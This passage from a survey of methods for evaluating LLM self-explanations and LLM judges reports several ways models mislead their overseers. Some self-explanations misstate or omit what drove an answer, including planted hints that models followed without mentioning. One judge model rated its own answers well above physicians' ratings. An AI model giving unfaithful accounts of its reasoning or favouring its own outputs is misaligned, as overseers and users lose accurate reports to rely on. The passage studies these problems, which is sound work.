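Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest LLM and in 6% to 9% for the commercial ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and hit the men. The definition includes cases where the observers would have been wrong even without the explanation, so these percentages overstate how often an explanation caused the mistake.

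In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age did not raise the rate of misleading explanations, but changing their education did. The researchers conclude that the explanations were misleading mostly because the LLMs described poorly how they used relevant facts, not because they hid social bias.

### Changed cases from real data

Mayne and colleagues took their changed cases from the same dataset rather than creating them by editing. They sorted numbers such as age into bands, then looked for other cases that differed in at most two features. They also made sure that each group of similar cases included both outcomes.

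Edited cases can be impossible, as can the inputs in deletion tests. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced an executive earning less than $3,000 a month and a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Changing one feature at a time also misses interactions between features.

The changed case must also stay close to the original. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier research, an LLM compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The observer must then predict whether the LLM will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on how the LLM represents the weight of a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation. When the researchers allowed up to three or five features to differ instead of one, the normalised gain for Qwen3-32B fell each time.

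Real data can hide a false explanation because some features nearly always change together. Suppose the bank's LLM bases its decisions on applicants' postcodes, but its explanations give income as the reason. If people in poorer areas mostly have lower incomes, an observer who believes the explanations will usually predict the decisions correctly. Pairs of applicants with the same income but different postcodes would expose the error, but the data may contain few of them. A bank that wants to test a particular feature should add such pairs and check that the applicants could exist.

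### People and LLMs as observers

All the observers in that experiment were LLMs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the test with people as well. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained their answers. The observers then predicted each LLM's answers to follow-up questions.

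The human observers were 28 student volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's answers and explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the questions a second time, which the study can't rule out because no group answered twice without an explanation.

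The LLM observers gained far more, about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. But people had to answer every question, while the LLMs could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. The table shows the results when GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to one set of follow-up questions.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4.1 answered | 76.8% | 91.9% |
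| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct, out of those it answered | 86.0% | 88.1% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 15 points under the study's scoring, but by only 2 points on the questions it chose to answer. The 2-point figure understates the gain, because GPT-4.1 answered more questions the second time and still got most of them right. A fairer comparison with people would score each question it declined as a coin toss. Its expected accuracy would then rise from 77.6% to about 85%, a gain of 7 points. So the explanations did help, but about half of the reported gain came from counting "can't guess" as wrong. The averages also call for some caution, because a few rows in the paper are inconsistent. In one, the LLM is listed as answering 52.8% of the questions but getting 56.1% of all the questions right, which is impossible.

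The people and the LLMs also made the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions, with or without explanations. Two observers guessing at random would agree on about half. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 are old models, and a newer one might match people better. Until someone shows that, a gain measured with LLM observers is weak evidence that explanations would help applicants or loan officers.

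The participants' notes help explain the small gain. Explanations were useful when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. One participant read that national programmes give eligible pupils free or cheaper lunches, and used this to work out GPT-4's answer on how many pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. Other explanations contained details that seemed relevant but did not determine the answer. For example, after reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that GPT-4 would consider police officers dangerous.

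### Correct predictions from the wrong cause

Mayne and colleagues treat better predictions as a sign that an explanation is faithful to the model. But Hong and Roth caution that an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the LLM reached its answer, because it might contain useful facts about the subject.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small open LLMs answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Reading Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of the other two LLMs' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on which LLM wrote the reasoning. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage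 never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which is enough to predict that an LLM will decline to say when the office was founded.

The study also found that a fixed template quoting the most influential sentence in the passage improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, depending on the LLM. When GPT-4o mini instead turned the attributions into a fluent one-sentence narrative, predictions improved by only about 2 points.

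In a similar comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an LLM in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest LLMs in each family, except for Gemini 3, which has only two.

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another LLM's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
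| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

The LLMs' own explanations did better in every family, and the differences are larger than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that LLMs have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's gave a mix of reasons, including low pay and a junior position. For a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company, the two LLMs gave different answers. All five observers predicted both answers correctly when they saw each LLM's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

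Still, another LLM's explanation produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Of a normalised gain of 0.35, then, only 0.02 to 0.04 clearly depends on an LLM explaining itself, so the figure doesn't mean that an explanation is 35% faithful. The rest could come from general information about the subject, or the LLMs could have decided for the same reasons, in which case one LLM's explanation would also be true of another.

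A low gain is just as hard to interpret. If observers already assume that missed payments led to a refusal, reading this in a faithful explanation won't improve their predictions.

How much explanations help also depends on the observer. Across all the LLMs, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. The normalised gains are 0.34 and 0.23, although Gemini made predictions for fewer pairs. Without explanations, observers predicted a different answer too often. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 39% of the time, and explanations cut this to 20%. Telling observers how rarely answers change might achieve part of that improvement, so it would be a useful control. The five observers largely agreed on which LLMs explained themselves better, so comparisons between LLMs are more reliable than any single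 score.

Some LLM observers may hardly use the explanations they are given. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to predict how smaller models would classify texts, such as short biographies by occupation. They chose the test texts so that the smaller model was wrong on half of them. An observer that always gave the true class would score 50%. On several datasets, observers that saw only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%, so they must have given the same wrong answer as the model on at least 40% of the texts it misclassified. Adding explanations made little difference, except when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

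One way to stop observers from solving the task themselves is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations for revealing what the labels stand for. The best-scoring explanation only linked each label to its real name, for example "Class 0" to "surgeon", and contained nothing about how the model decides. They recommend using such an explanation as a baseline, including more cases where the model is wrong, and choosing tasks that observers can't easily solve. Their observers were LLMs with at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger LLMs may use explanations better.

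The normalised gain can fall when a model becomes easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training LLMs to act in line with the rules they state. This training raised the accuracy of observers who did not see the stated rule from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the rule to improve their predictions. In the earlier example, if accuracy without explanations rose from 80% to 84% and accuracy with them stayed at 86%, the normalised gain would drop from 0.30 to 0.125, although observers with explanations would predict just as well as before. A bank comparing two versions of an LLM should look at both accuracies as well as the gain.

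### Answers that vary between runs

LLMs can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question more than once. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that this undermines faithfulness tests that change the input and compare the answers. A tester who runs each version of the input only once can't tell whether a different answer is due to the change or to chance. They also point out that removing a comma can change an LLM's answer.

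The objection also applies to simulatability, which they do not discuss. If an LLM refuses a particular application in eight runs out of ten, an observer can predict its decision correctly at most 80% of the time on average, however faithful the explanation is.

The best reply is to measure how much the answers vary. Mayne and colleagues had two LLMs answer every changed case many times and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting the most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this observer would reach a normalised gain of 0.78, compared with 0.36 for real observers. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.91 and 0.35. The same observer would predict about 94% of Qwen's answers and 97% of Gemma's correctly, while real observers reached 81% for both. Random variation therefore explains about a third of the remaining errors for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma.

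The researchers repeated the answers to the changed cases, which answers the objection for the predictions. It doesn't fully answer it for the explanations, because they used only one explanation of each original answer, and another run might have produced a better or worse one. They also tested sensitivity to wording by trying three versions of the instructions with Qwen3-32B on three datasets, and got normalised gains between 0.26 and 0.30. The versions differed only in the role they gave the LLM, such as physician or cardiologist, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of small punctuation changes, such as commas.

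An LLM can give different decisions and explanations when it is run again on the same application, so a bank that uses one to make decisions needs to run each application several times and generate several explanations. A conventional credit model normally gives the same score every time, so the bank only needs to repeat the LLM-written explanation.

### Planted hints

Earlier tests of self-explanations, such as those by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, planted a misleading hint in the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the method. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", where A was not the LLM's original answer. If the LLM switches to A, the hint must have influenced it, barring random variation, and its explanation should mention the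 professor. If the explanation doesn't, the tester labels it unfaithful.

When Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three small LLMs, at least 80% of the explanations failed. They argue that some of these explanations were incomplete rather than false, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. When Gemma 3 4B generated 16 explanations per question, at least one mentioned the professor in nearly 90% of cases. Generating more explanations hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a mark next to one of the options, so incompleteness may not account for those omissions. Even where more explanations do help, a loan applicant gets only one letter, which may leave out the real reason.

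A simulatability test can miss that an explanation left out the hint that decided an LLM's answer. The explanation might still describe the LLM's usual reasoning well enough for observers to predict its answers to ordinary questions.

Planted hints only work on LLMs that follow them. If a hint changes the answers to only two questions out of 100, the tester has only two explanations to check. Mayne and colleagues say that stronger LLMs increasingly resist such hints, and quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

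Researchers still use planted hints to test LLMs that reason before answering. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds, all pointing to a wrong answer, including a professor's opinion and information from someone who supposedly gained unauthorised access to the answer key. Its hints are more explicit than those in an earlier study, which may make LLMs more likely both to follow them and to admit it, so rates from the two studies are hard to compare. If an LLM ignores every hint, the test shows that it is hard to mislead in this way, but not whether its explanations are faithful.

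## Quality ratings given by language models

A narrative explaining a loan decision can match the SHAP table and help readers predict the model's decisions, yet be so badly written that the applicant stops reading. Checking tables and rerunning the model won't detect bad writing, so researchers ask LLM judges to rate qualities such as clarity, helpfulness and trustworthiness. A judge will give a score for any of these, even when it lacks the information to assess them.

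### From prompt to score

A judge's prompt usually contains a role, the text to rate, some background on the prediction and a rubric. In the helpfulness rubric from the energy-forecast study by Lukassen and colleagues, the judge takes the role of a reader with no training in machine learning or statistics who wants to know how close the forecast is likely to be. A score of 5 means the explanation makes this very clear, 3 means it provides some helpful information, and 1 means it doesn't help at all. Before scoring, the judge follows a list of steps, such as looking for plain language and for cues like recent errors or a range of uncertainty.

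This is a narrow kind of helpfulness, since an explanation could correctly give every reason for the forecast and still score low because it leaves out the likely error. Two studies that both report "helpfulness" may have measured different things, so the wording of the rubric matters more than the label.

In single scoring, the judge rates one text at a time. In paired scoring, it sees two texts about the same case and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. Single scores are easy to average, but a lenient judge may give almost everything a 4. Paired scoring can reveal smaller differences, but the preferred text may still be bad. It also takes more work, since comparing ten prompts with each other requires 45 pairs for every applicant.

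G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a method of single scoring. The judge first writes evaluation steps from a description of the criterion, then follows them to arrive at a score. Instead of taking only the number that the judge outputs, G-Eval uses the probability that the judge assigns to every possible score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \cdot p(i)$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the judge's probability of answering with the score *i* on a five-point scale. Suppose a judge rates three loan narratives for clarity:

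| Narrative | *p*(1) | *p*(2) | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | G-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 4.2 |

If the judge gave only its most likely score, A and B would both get a 4. Weighting the possible scores by their probabilities separates them. But A and C both get 4.2, although 4 is clearly the most likely score for A, while the probability for C is split between the lowest and highest scores. A bank should keep the probabilities as well as the score, and have someone read texts like C.

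In the original tests on summaries, G-Eval's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. A difference of 0.1 between two texts' scores may therefore mean little to a reader, even if the judge reproduces it every time.

### Position, length and family

A judge with position bias favours a text because of its position, such as being shown first. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good narratives 60% of the time. If the bank always shows the narrative from its old prompt first, the old prompt will win 60 to 40 without being any better. Randomising the order removes this advantage from the total, but the bias still affects each comparison. A stricter control is to run every pair in both orders and count a win only when the same narrative wins twice.

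Length bias is a preference for longer texts. Lukassen and colleagues limited it by capping every explanation at 200 words and six bullet points. Another control is to report results separately for texts that were longer and shorter than the ones they were compared with. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, where 149 US physicians compared four AI tools' answers to medical questions. Claude Opus 4.8's wins for accuracy exceeded its losses by 7 percentage points when its answer was the longer of the two, but its losses exceeded its wins by 21 points when its answer was the shorter.

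People may have a length bias too, or longer answers may really be better. A judge that ignored length might therefore agree less with human readers. The practical course for a bank is to work out with real applicants how long its letters should be, and then compare only narratives of similar length.

Own-family bias, also called self-preference, is a judge's tendency to favour texts from itself or from related LLMs. Hiding the writer's name does not prevent it. In the clinical study, GPT-5.5 was one of the four tools and also served as a judge. It wasn't told which answers were its own, but it still rated them much more favourably than the physicians did, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness. The physicians placed GPT-5.5 last on every criterion. The safest control is to use a judge from a developer whose LLMs wrote none of the texts.

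### Explanations of energy forecasts

In a January 2026 study, Lukassen and colleagues varied four factors to see which affected a judge's ratings. The study used forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use.

- Four forecasting models made the predictions.
- The writer received SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions.
- GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanation.
- The researchers tried eight ways of prompting, from a plain instruction to merging seven drafts into one.

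The researchers excluded combinations that made no sense. They did not pair SARIMAX, a classical statistical forecasting model, with attributions, and they did not give DeepSeek-R1 two prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, because it reasons that way anyway. That left 660 explanations. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored each of them with G-Eval, and the researchers averaged the two judges' scores. The table leaves out SARIMAX, so each row covers 198 texts.

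| Attributions in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Only the difference in relevance to experts was larger than chance would explain. Which model wrote the explanation mattered far more than the attributions did. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama-3-8B 3.90. The choice of model accounted for about half of the variation in relevance to experts, and the attributions for 2%.

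These 594 texts describe only nine forecasts, one from each of the three remaining models for each of the three weeks the researchers picked. Some of the differences might not hold for other weeks or households.

The writer that received no attributions still had the forecast, the forecasting model's error statistics, the past seven weeks' consumption, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. Under the rubric, the judge assesses accuracy only against the information supplied and must not penalise an explanation for lacking anything else. The accuracy score of 4.49 therefore means that the texts mostly repeated those figures correctly. It cannot show whether they gave the model's reasons correctly, because the prompt contained no reasons to compare them with. The small effect of attributions on the scores is therefore not a good reason for a bank to stop computing them.

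A loan narrative written without attributions might read, "You have missed three payments and have spent nine years in the same job, and both raised your risk." Both facts are correct, but the claim that the job raised the risk is false. An LLM judge that has only the application can confirm the facts, but it can check that claim only against its general knowledge of how credit models behave, so a wrong reason that sounded more sensible would probably pass.

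When the prompt includes SHAP values, the accuracy score also covers the signs and rough sizes of the attributions, so the scores of 4.53 and 4.49 measure different things. A fairer comparison would check every text against the SHAP table, including those generated without it. The scores for those texts would then show how often an LLM gives the correct reasons without the SHAP values.

The rubrics may also favor texts that reassure the reader. The top score for relevance to lay readers goes to texts that are extremely helpful for "understanding and trusting the prediction". Explanations of the most accurate forecasting model averaged 4.53 on this criterion, and those of the least accurate one averaged 4.12. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that better models lead to better explanations. But an honest explanation of a poor model has to warn the reader not to rely on it, and the judges may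 have given lower scores because of such warnings.

### When the writer is also the judge

The two judges were GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote 180 of the 660 explanations, and GPT-4o, which is from the same family as GPT-4, wrote 240. Of the models that wrote explanations, only Llama-3-8B was neither a judge nor from the same family as one.

Averaging two judges' scores reduces their biases but does not remove them. Suppose a DeepSeek judge and a GPT judge each add 0.4 points to texts from their own model family. After averaging, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o each gain 0.2 points and Llama-3-8B gains nothing. The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o remains fair, but their leads over Llama-3-8B each grow by 0.2 points.

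If DeepSeek-R1 were the only judge to favour its own explanations, half of that bias would be included in its 0.37-point lead over GPT-4o. The bias would have to be 0.74 points to explain the whole lead. That is a lot on a five-point scale, so at least part of the lead is probably real. Scores from a third judge, unrelated to any of the writers, would give a better idea of how much.

In one of the eight prompting methods, GPT-4o also scored each draft during the writing, and the writer revised until all four scores were at least 4 or it reached the sixth attempt. The final texts averaged 4.35, the same as texts from the plain instruction.

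### Four simulated readers

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, September 2026) used GPT-5.4 for 17,252 evaluations of explanations. These explanations were the direct output of SHAP, LIME and three other methods, such as lists of numbers and plots, rather than narratives. In each evaluation, GPT-5.4 gave eight scores from 1 to 7, with a reason of at most 15 words for each.

The prompt started with one of four personas: a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The end user had "no technical background" and wanted a simple explanation to help decide whether to trust the result. GPT-5.4 rated the simplicity of explanations 1.84 points lower as the end user than as the developer. The persona accounted for 71% of the variation in simplicity scores, but only 7% of the variation in faithfulness scores.

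The direction of these differences is plausible, but the researchers did not compare any persona with people in that role. The results show that GPT-5.4 reacts to being told it has no technical background. Real applicants might struggle less than the simulated one, or struggle with different things, such as a word an LLM would never find difficult.

GPT-5.4 rated faithfulness, or how closely an explanation reflected the machine learning model's real reasoning, without being able to run the model. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared these ratings with scores from a deletion test, where higher is better. The correlation was −0.127, but it would be clearly positive if the ratings captured what the test measures.

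The ratings seem to reflect reputation and presentation. The prompt named the explanation method, which alone accounted for 87% of the variation in faithfulness scores. SHAP scored 2.2 points higher than LIME. The prompt also named the type of model, and explanations of logistic regression, which is known for being easy to interpret, got higher faithfulness scores than explanations of neural networks. Adding a plot to the text raised the average score on all eight criteria, including faithfulness. One test would be to shuffle the SHAP values among the features and see whether the faithfulness score falls.

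The faithfulness ratings correlated with stability (up to 0.749). But Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, so much of this correlation may come from the difference between the two methods.

### Agreement on averages

The main evidence that GPT-5.4's ratings resemble people's is a correlation of 0.693 between two sets of 32 average ratings. For the first set, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of a prediction about whether one customer would leave a telephone company, then averaged their ratings of the four text-only explanations on each of eight criteria. The second set is GPT-5.4's corresponding ratings, averaged across the four personas.

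A correlation of this size is possible even if the judge always prefers the wrong explanation. Here is an invented example with two explanations and two criteria:

| | People's average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, clarity | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Explanation B, clarity | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Explanation A, actionability | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Explanation B, actionability | 3.0 | 3.0 |

People prefer A on both criteria, while the judge prefers B. The Spearman correlation across the four rows is still 0.6, because people and the judge both rate each explanation higher for clarity than for actionability. GPT-5.4's ratings are also higher for clarity, averaging 5.70 compared with 2.89 for actionability across the text-only evaluations. Part of the 0.693 correlation could therefore come from differences between the criteria.

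A bank that wants to choose between explanations needs the correlation between GPT-5.4's ratings and people's ratings within each criterion. It was 1.000 for simplicity, 0.389 for clarity and −0.894 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 put the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. None of these figures is reliable, because there were only four explanations. A judge that ordered them at random would get 1.000 once in 24 attempts on average.

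Averaging over people also hides disagreement. If half the applicants rate a letter 6 for clarity and the other half rate it 2, a judge that rates it 4 matches the average but is two points off for every applicant. To find out whether a judge can assess individual letters, a bank would have to compare the judge's ratings with those of individual readers, letter by letter.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared judges by running 9,988 of the prompts again with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.80 for simplicity but only 0.42 for trust calibration, which is how well an explanation helps readers trust the model neither too much nor too little. For overall interpretability, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with GPT-5.4's and about zero with Claude's. So the rating of a single explanation can depend heavily on the choice of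 judge. Agreement between judges doesn't show that their ratings are correct. GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 for faithfulness, perhaps because both models have learned that SHAP has a good reputation.

### Thirty-eight people and 38 runs

An earlier study, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave the same task to 38 people and two LLMs, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, each run 38 times. The task used a neural network that tells two species of iris apart by the size of their petals and sepals. For each of six flowers, participants received a LIME explanation, a similar flower from the training data, or no explanation. They named the species and rated five statements, including one that the explanation was useful for their decision.

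Like the people, both LLMs gave the lowest ratings when there was no explanation. GPT-4o's ratings of LIME were close to people's on all five statements, but its ratings of the similar flowers differed significantly on four. Mistral's ratings differed from people's on four statements for LIME and on none for the similar flowers. Understandability was the only quality on which both LLMs' ratings stayed close to people's, and only when there was an explanation.

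Ratings from 38 runs of an LLM are not equivalent to ratings from 38 people. Wang and colleagues report a statistic that divides the differences between the three conditions by the spread of ratings within each. For understandability, it was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o gave almost the same answers every time. More runs would give a more precise estimate of GPT-4o's average rating, but they wouldn't add the opinions of more people.

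GPT-4o also rated the explanations as far more useful for its decisions than no explanation, yet its accuracy in naming the species did not depend on whether it saw an explanation or which one it saw. People's accuracy did vary, and was lowest without an explanation. Both LLMs are now old, and the task would probably be even easier for a current one, leaving less room for an explanation to help.

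### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, took this approach further in November 2026. They adapted five published studies and had 14 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, take the place of the participants. In three of the studies, the LLMs did the participants' task:

- adjusting training data to make a classifier more accurate
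- learning a rule from explained examples
- predicting people's incomes with the help of an AI system

In the other two, they rated how likely they were to see a recommended film or to follow advice on getting a loan.

The researchers then ranked the types of explanation, including no explanation, by how well people did with each, and checked whether the LLM's results came out in the same order. For the loan advice, they checked whether an LLM was less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes. The average Spearman correlation was 0.65. GPT-5 mini had the highest average at 0.88, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.71 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.61, so a newer or larger LLM was not necessarily a better substitute for people.

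Kenny and colleagues explain why an LLM can get the order right even when its scores are wrong. If *h* is people's average for a type of explanation and *e* is the LLM's error, the order of types A and B is certain to survive when

$$|e_A - e_B| < |h_A - h_B|$$

Suppose people give A an average rating of 5.0 and B 4.0, and the LLM overrates A by 0.3 and B by 0.9. The LLM's ratings are then 5.3 and 4.9, so A still comes first. If people's averages were 4.3 and 4.0, the same errors would give 4.6 and 4.9, and B would come first.

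The 0.65 needs some caution because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three things correlate positively with the correct one. The human order is sometimes uncertain too. In the study on learning a rule, people were right 63.6% of the time with one type of explanation, 61.4% with another and 59.0% with neither, but the analysis treats this order as fixed. The main results also exclude a test with short biographies, because the LLMs could already classify the biographies well without help.

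According to Kenny and colleagues, the rankings are most reliable when the explanations differ in kind and people respond to them very differently. A bank could use this method to discard a type of explanation that does clearly worse than the others. It would be much less reliable for choosing between two wordings of the same refusal letter.

### Specialists and judges on the same answers

The clinical study of June 2026 tested judges on texts that are harder to tell apart. Feng and colleagues collected 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a specialised medical AI tool. Physicians in each question's specialty compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five criteria, including accuracy, completeness and how easy the answer was to verify. The three general-purpose LLMs then judged the same pairs, with names hidden and the order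 randomised. They were prompted to act as an expert US physician, so the study compares LLMs playing that role with actual physicians.

The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on all five criteria. The judges generally agreed about the best tool but not about the other three. Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure the agreement. It is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The four tools form six pairs per criterion, or 30 across all five.

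| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 put fewer than 15 pairs in the right order, so it cannot have ranked OpenEvidence first on every criterion, which would have given at least 15. Combining the judges gave a worse result than using Gemini or Claude alone. The judges also exaggerated the differences between tools, relative to the physicians' ratings.

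Some of the disagreement is less serious than it looks. Claude and Gemini were nearly level on accuracy among the physicians who saw the answers without citations, so a judge that ranked them in the opposite order made no real mistake. The physicians also disagreed with each other at times. When two of them rated the same pair, their ratings were within one step on the five-point scale about 75% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the criteria and 0.09 for ease of verification. But neither the near tie nor the physicians' disagreement justifies GPT-5.5's high ratings of its own answers, which the physicians clearly placed last.

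OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers have no ties to the company. Its involvement calls for caution about the claim that its tool is best, but matters less for the comparison of LLM judges, which were given the same answers as the physicians. The judges used minimal reasoning, and newer LLMs have since replaced them. They also rated answers to medical questions, so the results could be different for explanations of predictions.

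The clinical results are compatible with those of Kenny and colleagues. An LLM's rating errors have little effect on a ranking when they affect all the options equally or when the options differ widely in quality. GPT-5.5 rated its own answer too highly among four fluent answers, which changed their order.

### What a judge needs besides the text

Some properties of an explanation are visible in its text, such as long sentences, unexplained jargon or a missing statement about uncertainty. Assessing others requires giving the judge more information or using a different kind of test.

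| Property of a loan narrative | What the text alone does not contain |
|---|---|
| Plain wording, good structure, suitable length | Nothing further |
| Clear to applicants | Ratings from real applicants, to check the judge against |
| Faithful to the attributions | The SHAP table |
| Faithful to the model | Results from rerunning the model with changed data |
| Deserving of trust | The model's record of errors |
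| Actionable | What the applicant can change, and how the model would respond |
| Useful to a loan officer | Decisions made with and without the narrative |

A language model judge can give a wrong rating even when it has the information it needs. Explingo's grader had the SHAP values and still rejected some accurate narratives. But without that information, a judge can only rate how accurate, faithful or trustworthy a text sounds.

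Rewording the rubric often fixes this. A judge can check whether a refusal letter gives a direction for each factor, explains what "card utilisation" means and tells the applicant how to challenge an error in their file, but it cannot determine from the text alone whether the letter is trustworthy. A person can make the same checks on a sample of letters, which makes the judge's mistakes easy to count.

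## Whether readers decide better with the explanation

A loan officer might like a narrative, follow the model's recommendation more often because of it, and make worse decisions. Questionnaires measure whether readers like an explanation. Researchers measure how far readers follow the model by comparing readers' answers before and after they see its advice. To show that an explanation is useful, researchers also need to know which answers were right.

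### Liking, following and being right

Suppose the bank tests its narratives on 20 old applications for which it knows the right decision. In all 20, the officer's first decision differs from the model's recommendation. The only options are to approve or refuse, so either the model or the officer is right in each case. The model is right in 8 and the officer in 12.

| | Without narratives | With narratives |
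|---|---|---|
| Officer switches when the model is right | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Officer switches when the model is wrong | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Officer follows the model | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Final decision is correct | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Acceptance of the model's advice rises from 40% to 70%, but accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. A bank that recorded only acceptance would conclude that the narratives had helped readers decide better.

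When the answer is a number, researchers often measure acceptance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1 - m}$$

Here *p*₁ is the reader's first estimate, *p*₂ is the estimate after the advice, and *m* is the model's estimate. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used the weight of advice to study how clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. If a clinician first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 34, and the clinician changes to 33, the weight of advice is 3/4. A value of 0 means the clinician kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the model's. Negative values mean they moved away from the model's estimate, and values above 1 mean they moved past it. The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the model's, so the study left out such cases.

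The weight of advice does not depend on the true answer, so Nicolson and colleagues classify each case by whether the clinician moved towards the model's estimate and whether that estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one. Moving towards a worse estimate is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a better one is under-reliance. The other two cases are appropriate reliance. If the fetus in the example is really 31 weeks old, the clinician's first estimate was one week off and the model's was three weeks off, so the change to 33 was over-reliance.

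This definition doesn't account for the accuracy of the final estimate. A clinician who went from 30 weeks to 31 and was then exactly right would also count as over-relying, because the model's estimate was further from the truth than the clinician's first one. An evaluation should therefore also report the size of the final errors.

### Four tasks on energy forecasts

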